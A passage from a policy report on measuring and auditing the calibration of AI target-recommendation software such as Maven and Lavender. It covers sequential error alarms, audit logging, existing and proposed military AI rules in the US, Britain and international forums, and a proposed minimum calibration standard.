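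So the total has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often staff look. With 14 correct nominations and 6 errors, it stands at

3⁶ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁴ = 21.6

which is just enough for an alarm. The evidence that looked like a 1 percent fluke barely passes a 5 percent limit once staff allow for constant checking. If they had chosen 80 percent as the worrying accuracy, the total would be only 12.3 and they would have to keep counting. They can't switch to 70 percent after seeing the errors, because that would bring back the problem of repeated chances.

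*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* uses the same kind of ratio to compare a corrected model with the original, so the total could also help staff judge a version that has been running silently. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* notes that the average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if they are related. A unit could therefore average the totals for its score bands for a single system-wide alarm. However, averaging can hide a problem in one band. For example, totals of 21.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 average only 6.

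#### Late results and shared causes

Simple multiplication is also valid only if each error is new evidence, so staff should count all nominations that trace to one informant as a single case.

Late results are a related problem, because the software makes many more recommendations before anyone learns how the first one turned out. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) shows that the evidence from successive forecasts can simply be multiplied when each result arrives before the next forecast, but that longer delays require another way of combining it. According to *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, one such method severely dampens the running total of evidence, so real problems take longer to detect.

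*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that one type of sequential alarm, tested on real forecasts, went off in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tested because the data violated the alarm's assumptions. In that study, the automatic response to alarms did more damage than the alarms did. An army should therefore try its alarm on an archived period when the software was known to be working, and decide in advance what an alarm will trigger. If an alarm were false, requiring a second source for nominations in the affected band would do much less harm than switching everything off.

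*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an opinion article by Brian Hudson (2026), suggests the "error budget" from software engineering as a model. When a service fails more often than agreed, its developers stop releasing new features until they understand why. Hudson complains that the Pentagon has no clear public rule that makes it slow down after grave civilian harm.

#### When verification is biased

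No alarm threshold can correct for a biased choice of cases. Suppose 100 nominations scored 0.9 include 10 mistakes, as they should. Neighbours' complaints reveal 6 of the mistakes, while staff confirm only 14 of the 90 correct nominations. The checked cases again include 6 errors in 20, so the alarm goes off even though the software is perfectly calibrated at that score.

The opposite bias is more dangerous because it can hide overconfidence. If secondary explosions confirm the real ammunition stores while most mistakes go undiscovered, the share of known cases that were correct can match the score of 0.9 even when the true share is lower, and no alarm is raised. Staff should base the alarm only on cases drawn at random for audit, and investigate complaints separately.

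### What to record at the moment of recommendation

Later checks are possible only if the system saves certain facts when it makes the recommendation, before anyone knows how things will turn out.

| Record | Why staff need it later |
|---|---|
| The score, as the officer saw it | A recalculated score may differ if the software has changed |
| The model version and its settings | Results from different versions shouldn't count as one record |
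| The input data, with the date of each item | Staff can re-score the case and see which items were out of date |
| The reviewer's judgement before seeing the score | It separates what the officer thought from what the software suggested |
| The decision, its time and the reason | Staff can compare overrides and review times with outcomes |
| The chance that the audit would select the case | Staff need it to weight the audited cases correctly |

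Central Command said it did not know whether AI was involved in the 2024 air strike that killed a civilian. A log like this would have let it answer. It could also help with the dispute over Minab. Torpey notes that it isn't clear why some users expected Maven to flag stale records. A saved copy of the screen would show whether the record had a date beside it and whether anything suggested that the software had checked the record.

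Someone also has to maintain the log. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data needed for two other military planning tasks exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. They recommend data and evaluation support teams at the major American commands. Those teams could match the scores to outcomes that become known long after the officers involved have left their posts.

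The software can save nearly all of this automatically. Only the officer's own judgement takes extra time to record. At ten seconds for each of 240 nominations, this would take 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

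## Testing rules in force and proposed

Governments wrote most of their rules on military AI for weapons that pick their own targets, so software that only recommends targets often falls outside them. A rule helps someone check a targeting score only if it covers such software, requires measuring its error rate or calibration, requires that measurement to continue after deployment, and requires the results to be reported to someone who can act on them. None of the rules below meets all four conditions.

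| Rule | Covers recommendations? | Error rate or calibration? | Checks after deployment? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only inside a weapon system | No figure set | Retesting after changes | Pentagon officials |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes | No common figure | Yes | Ministry of Defence |
| Article 36 legal review | Disputed | No | Up to each state | The reviewing state |
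| 2023 Political Declaration | Yes | No | Yes, but not binding | Up to each state |
| US House bill, section 1524 | Yes | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon |
| US Senate committee bill, section 1647 | AI used in targeting | No figure set | A record of incidents | Mainly the Pentagon |

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires "rigorous" hardware and software checks and "realistic" operational tests for weapons with autonomous functions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). If developers later change the system, they have to test it again. The directive doesn't state how often a weapon may be wrong or require anyone to compare its confidence with outcomes.

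The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It covers a missile that homes in on a target chosen by an officer, because the missile counts as a semi-autonomous weapon. But unless the program that put the target on the officer's list is built into the weapon, it may be exempt, even though it had more influence on what the missile hit.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the human-on-the-loop arrangement to the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised weapons, which the directive covers. If the platform sends the order even when the officer does nothing, the platform and the weapon together arguably form an autonomous weapon, but they don't if the platform waits for the officer to click. The officer who studied 20 of 240 nominations and signed for the whole list did click, so the directive would treat all 240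 as human choices.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover the software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drone or missile. Its proposed definition still requires the software to be able to select and engage targets without further human intervention. Lavender would not meet that definition, nor would Maven when an officer approves each strike. But CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a program that nominates a warehouse. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two wordings.

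It has a chance to do so because on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year afterwards. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth what would limit the risks if the new version compressed testing. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December.

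### Testing guidance and the January memorandum

The Pentagon's operational test office has had a separate manual for AI-enabled systems since December 2024. The manual isn't limited to weapons, but it applies only to programmes that the office oversees. Maven became more likely to be one of them in March 2026, when the deputy defense secretary made it a formal programme of record. The manual covers how to plan and run tests but sets no limit on wrong nominations. The office reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, so its findings can reach more people than most, but it now has about half its former staff.

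Hegseth's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026 emphasizes speed. It lists testing and certification among the barriers to fielding, and calls for new commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release. Nine people would need about 30 days to fully investigate 86 nominations, which is enough to check one score band.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memorandum "apparently" removed Directive 3000.09's requirement for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the requirement as established policy in July, and a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the department maintains the directive and always has a human in the loop for critical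 operational decisions. The requirement therefore seems to have remained formally in force, at least until the revision.

The memorandum also required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reports. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable for choosing targets can no longer use the contract to prevent that use. This makes the military's own tests more important.

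Those tests also need repeating when a model changes. In a sworn court declaration from June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven workflows in the Iran war. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the officer said in the declaration that these workflows had helped deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The directive's retesting rule would cover a change to a missile's software, but it doesn't clearly cover replacing the language model inside Maven.

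The memorandum may help bring together scores and outcomes, which nobody can compare while they are in different commands' files. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that it gave the Pentagon's chief AI office authority to get data from the units that hold it.

### Britain, and the legal review of weapons

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy from November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including decision support. It requires project teams to assess risks and to keep testing and monitoring a system throughout its life. It leaves the performance requirements to each project, so two targeting programs could pass with different error rates. People outside the projects might not learn those rates.

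Its standard for people is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies how thorough a review must be.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, though the US reviews new weapons under its own policy. Kwik (2025) notes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that lawyers still debate whether decision-support systems count as means or methods of warfare.

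If an army routinely bombs the people whom a program rates highly, the program is part of how that army fights, which is roughly what "method of warfare" means. A lawyer who thinks such programs don't need weapons review can point out that a recommendation injures nobody, and that armies have never sent maps or binoculars for review. But a map doesn't rank 37,000 people, and a review limited to software that nominates targets or proposes strikes would exclude maps.

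Even then, an Article 36 review would produce a legal opinion, and the article doesn't require a calibration table. The reviewers might well ask for error rates, since without them a lawyer can hardly judge whether a program distinguishes fighters from civilians. But the protocol doesn't oblige the state to publish the reviewers' findings.

### Declarations and the talks in Geneva

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 governments have endorsed, covers military AI in general. This includes recommendation systems, whether a human approves each action or supervises and can step in. The declaration calls for rigorous testing across a system's life and for training that reduces automation bias. But it isn't binding and sets no acceptable error rate, and a government could claim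 to comply without showing anyone its tests.

The same is broadly true of REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. Its 2024 meeting in Seoul produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action".

The United Nations discusses the two kinds of system separately. In June 2026 it held informal exchanges on AI in the military domain, but such exchanges don't produce rules. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a Human Rights Watch briefing for those exchanges, describes AI that contributes to decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. This plainly includes Lavender and Maven.

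The talks that may produce rules are narrower. A group of government experts in Geneva has drafted a text on lethal autonomous weapons that contains both prohibitions and regulations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls this structure and its emphasis on the role of humans a valuable framework. On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave the experts two years to write them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding.

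The mandate covers only autonomous weapons, so a clause against automation bias would protect against mistakes by someone supervising such a weapon but would not clearly apply to an officer approving a list of buildings for a piloted aircraft to bomb. A human-on-the-loop platform could fall within the rules if the experts treat the software and the weapon as one system, a question of definition that the Pentagon also faces.

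### The bills in Congress

In May and June 2026, US senators introduced several bills on military AI. Just Security compares them and finds wide agreement on testing but little detail on what a successful test should show.

Senator Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, has the most extensive test requirements, including tests with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how people and machines work together. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review. This would miss mistakes the system makes with high confidence, like those of the Air Force's missile recogniser.

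Only Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill includes a comparison of error rates. It would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but the defense secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than a trained human operator's.

Parts of these bills reached the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted the prohibition without the waiver, which makes it stricter. Leaving out the waiver also removed the comparison of error rates, which was a condition for granting it.

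The committee's text would apply to autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to keep records of target selection data and logic. These records would be very useful for checking calibration if they included the score the officer saw, though someone would still have to add the outcomes.

The Senate text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help engineers find faults, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because it wouldn't include the total number of recommendations. Twelve reported mistakes would be a much worse result in 200 recommendations than in 20,000.

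The House version has the clearest language on recommendations. Section 1524 would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI-enabled systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. The updated policy would have to cover testing, auditability and training, among other things, but the section would leave the details to the Pentagon. The Pentagon could comply with a strict calibration requirement or with another instruction to test "rigorously".

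As of mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version was still the committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators from both chambers have to agree on a final version and could drop either section.

Just Security questions whether the Senate bills would cover early enough stages of targeting. The bills focus on the decision to use force, but target development may have largely settled that decision weeks earlier. If officers approve or reject a file that software assembled, a rule about their final decision does not require anyone to test the file.

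### What researchers and humanitarian groups ask for

Kwik, of the Asser Institute, wants armies to learn from failures that no test could have predicted. In one of his hypothetical cases, officers under pressure type urgent questions into a targeting program based on a language model. The model has learned to treat urgency as a request for speed over accuracy, so it misidentifies targets. Earlier tests hadn't revealed the problem, perhaps because the testers were calm and worded their questions differently.

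As a remedy, he proposes that reviewers reopen the approval of a system when its use reveals something new, and that units report failures during operations so that others can adapt immediately. He presents this as best practice, which existing law may not require. It could work well against faults that repeat, but it depends on someone noticing the first one. In his example, the officers used the program for a month before a human rights group's report exposed the mistakes. If no investigator can enter a district, the first review might never start.

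The evaluation teams that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose for the major commands could do some of this work. They want the chief AI office to pay for the teams and staff them with people who have relevant expertise. Their proposal doesn't specify what the teams must measure, so it would fit well with a standard that does.

Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS argue that the Pentagon lacks a systematic framework for benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems with known answers. Defence accounts for only about 2 percent of AI evaluation efforts, and most of that concerns areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. A targeting benchmark would let a buyer compare programs on the same 1,000 buildings. It could also test calibration if each program had to give a probability with every answer. But a good result on a benchmark from one war is weak evidence of how a program will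 perform in a city with a different base rate, and a benchmark soon stops being a valid test if its problems leak into training data.

The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that AI should support human decisions on force, not replace them. In practice, people must have the time and information to check an output against other sources. An army could meet this demand only by limiting how many target nominations each officer handles.

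The bipartisan Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up similar concerns at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Its witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two research institutes. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The commission can publicise a problem but cannot advance legislation.

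### Should there be a pass mark?

People who want faster adoption object that a fixed standard could delay software that is already better than the staff it assists. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from using autonomous systems in Ukraine. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that mistakes persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures, citing NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 US strike on a hospital in Kunduz.

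A fixed accuracy threshold can do harm. A rule that requires 90 percent accuracy would reject software that is right 88 percent of the time, even if the analysts who do the work instead are right only 84 percent of the time.

Very strict thresholds are also impractical to verify. To show with 95 percent confidence that software is right at least 90 percent of the time, a tester needs 29 correct answers out of 29. Showing 99 percent accuracy takes 299 correct answers without a mistake, and 99.9 percent takes 2,995. Even software that is right 95 percent of the time has only a 23 percent chance of passing the 29-answer test.

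The objection about delay is weaker for measurement. The 36 checks needed for four score bands, three districts and three classes of target would occupy about 27 analysts for a year. Assuming each analyst costs $250,000, the total would be under $7 million, about 0.01 percent of the roughly $54 billion that the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare group for 2027. Good analysts may be harder to find in wartime than the money, but they can do much of the work on archived nominations before the software reaches a unit.

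Those who want a stated error rate argue that commanders can't judge proportionality or take proper precautions without one. Kwik reports a related concern that people who can't predict how a system will behave may be unable to carry out their precautionary duties.

Suppose that bombing an ammunition store would kill 2 civilians next door, and bombing a working grain depot would kill those 2 and 10 workers. If 90 of 100 nominated targets are ammunition stores and the rest are grain depots, the strikes kill 300 civilians and destroy 90 stores. If only 60 are ammunition stores, the strikes kill 600 civilians and destroy 60 stores, so civilian deaths per store destroyed triple from 3.3 to 10. A commander who sees a confidence of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6 would badly underestimate how many civilians the campaign will kill for each store it destroys.

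Still, the claim that "no commander can judge" is too strong. Commanders have always acted on informants whose error rates nobody knew, and the law requires reasonable decisions based on the information available. If an unknown error rate made an attack unlawful, hardly any attack in history would have been lawful. The better argument rests on the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Software, unlike an informant, can be tested by having it answer 1,000 old questions again. If an army could measure the error rate by paying a few analysts, not knowing it is harder to excuse.

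The Pentagon's position strengthens that argument. Its official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI. If so, the operator has a strong claim to know how often the software is wrong.

Slotkin's comparison with human operators looks like a sensible compromise, but it needs a definition of "error rate". Lavender's reported error rate could be 10 percent or 0.16 percent depending on the denominator, so an army that chose its own denominator could pass almost any test.

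It also needs a margin. If the software and the operators are equally good, the software will look worse in about half of all tests by chance. If the software errs 8 percent of the time and people err 10 percent, showing that it is better takes about 2,500 verified nominations for each, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power. If both err 10 percent of the time, showing only that the software is no more than 5 percentage points worse takes about 450 each. Having both judge the same nominations would reduce these numbers.

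A workable rule could therefore require every army to measure and report the error rate, but let the maximum acceptable rate depend on the use. A program that suggests where to send a drone can be allowed a much higher error rate than one that proposes where to drop a bomb. The army would have to set each maximum before it saw the results, because otherwise it could choose whatever rate the software had achieved.

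### What a calibration standard would need

None of these rules or proposals sets out a calibration standard. The following minimum is an inference from what they ask for and what they leave out:

- The developer states what each score claims, such as "this building holds ammunition now", and what would count as being wrong. Lawyers approve the definition before anyone tests the software.
- Evaluators draw the test cases at random from all the nominations, including those that officers would reject, plus a sample of buildings that the software passed over.
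- The people who establish the truth don't see the score, use evidence that the software didn't have, and may answer "unknown". The report gives the range that the unknown cases allow.
- Results appear by score band, with the number of cases and the margin of error, and separately for the places and classes of target where mistakes would kill the most civilians.
- Human analysts judge the same nominations without the software, so that the comparison Slotkin proposed has something to rest on.
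- A result expires after a fixed period, or sooner if the army changes the model, the sensor or the theatre. Kwik's reports of unexpected failures would also trigger a new test.
- Evaluators outside the unit's chain of command keep the records and send them to a body that can suspend the software, such as the test office. The legislature gets at least a classified copy.
- Officers see the current result next to the score.

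With the last item in place, the officer reviewing the warehouse would see more than the score of 0.9. The screen might also show that investigators had checked 86 suspected ammunition stores that were in towns and had scores of about 0.9, that 61 of them held ammunition, and that the true rate for such buildings is therefore probably between 61 and 81 percent.
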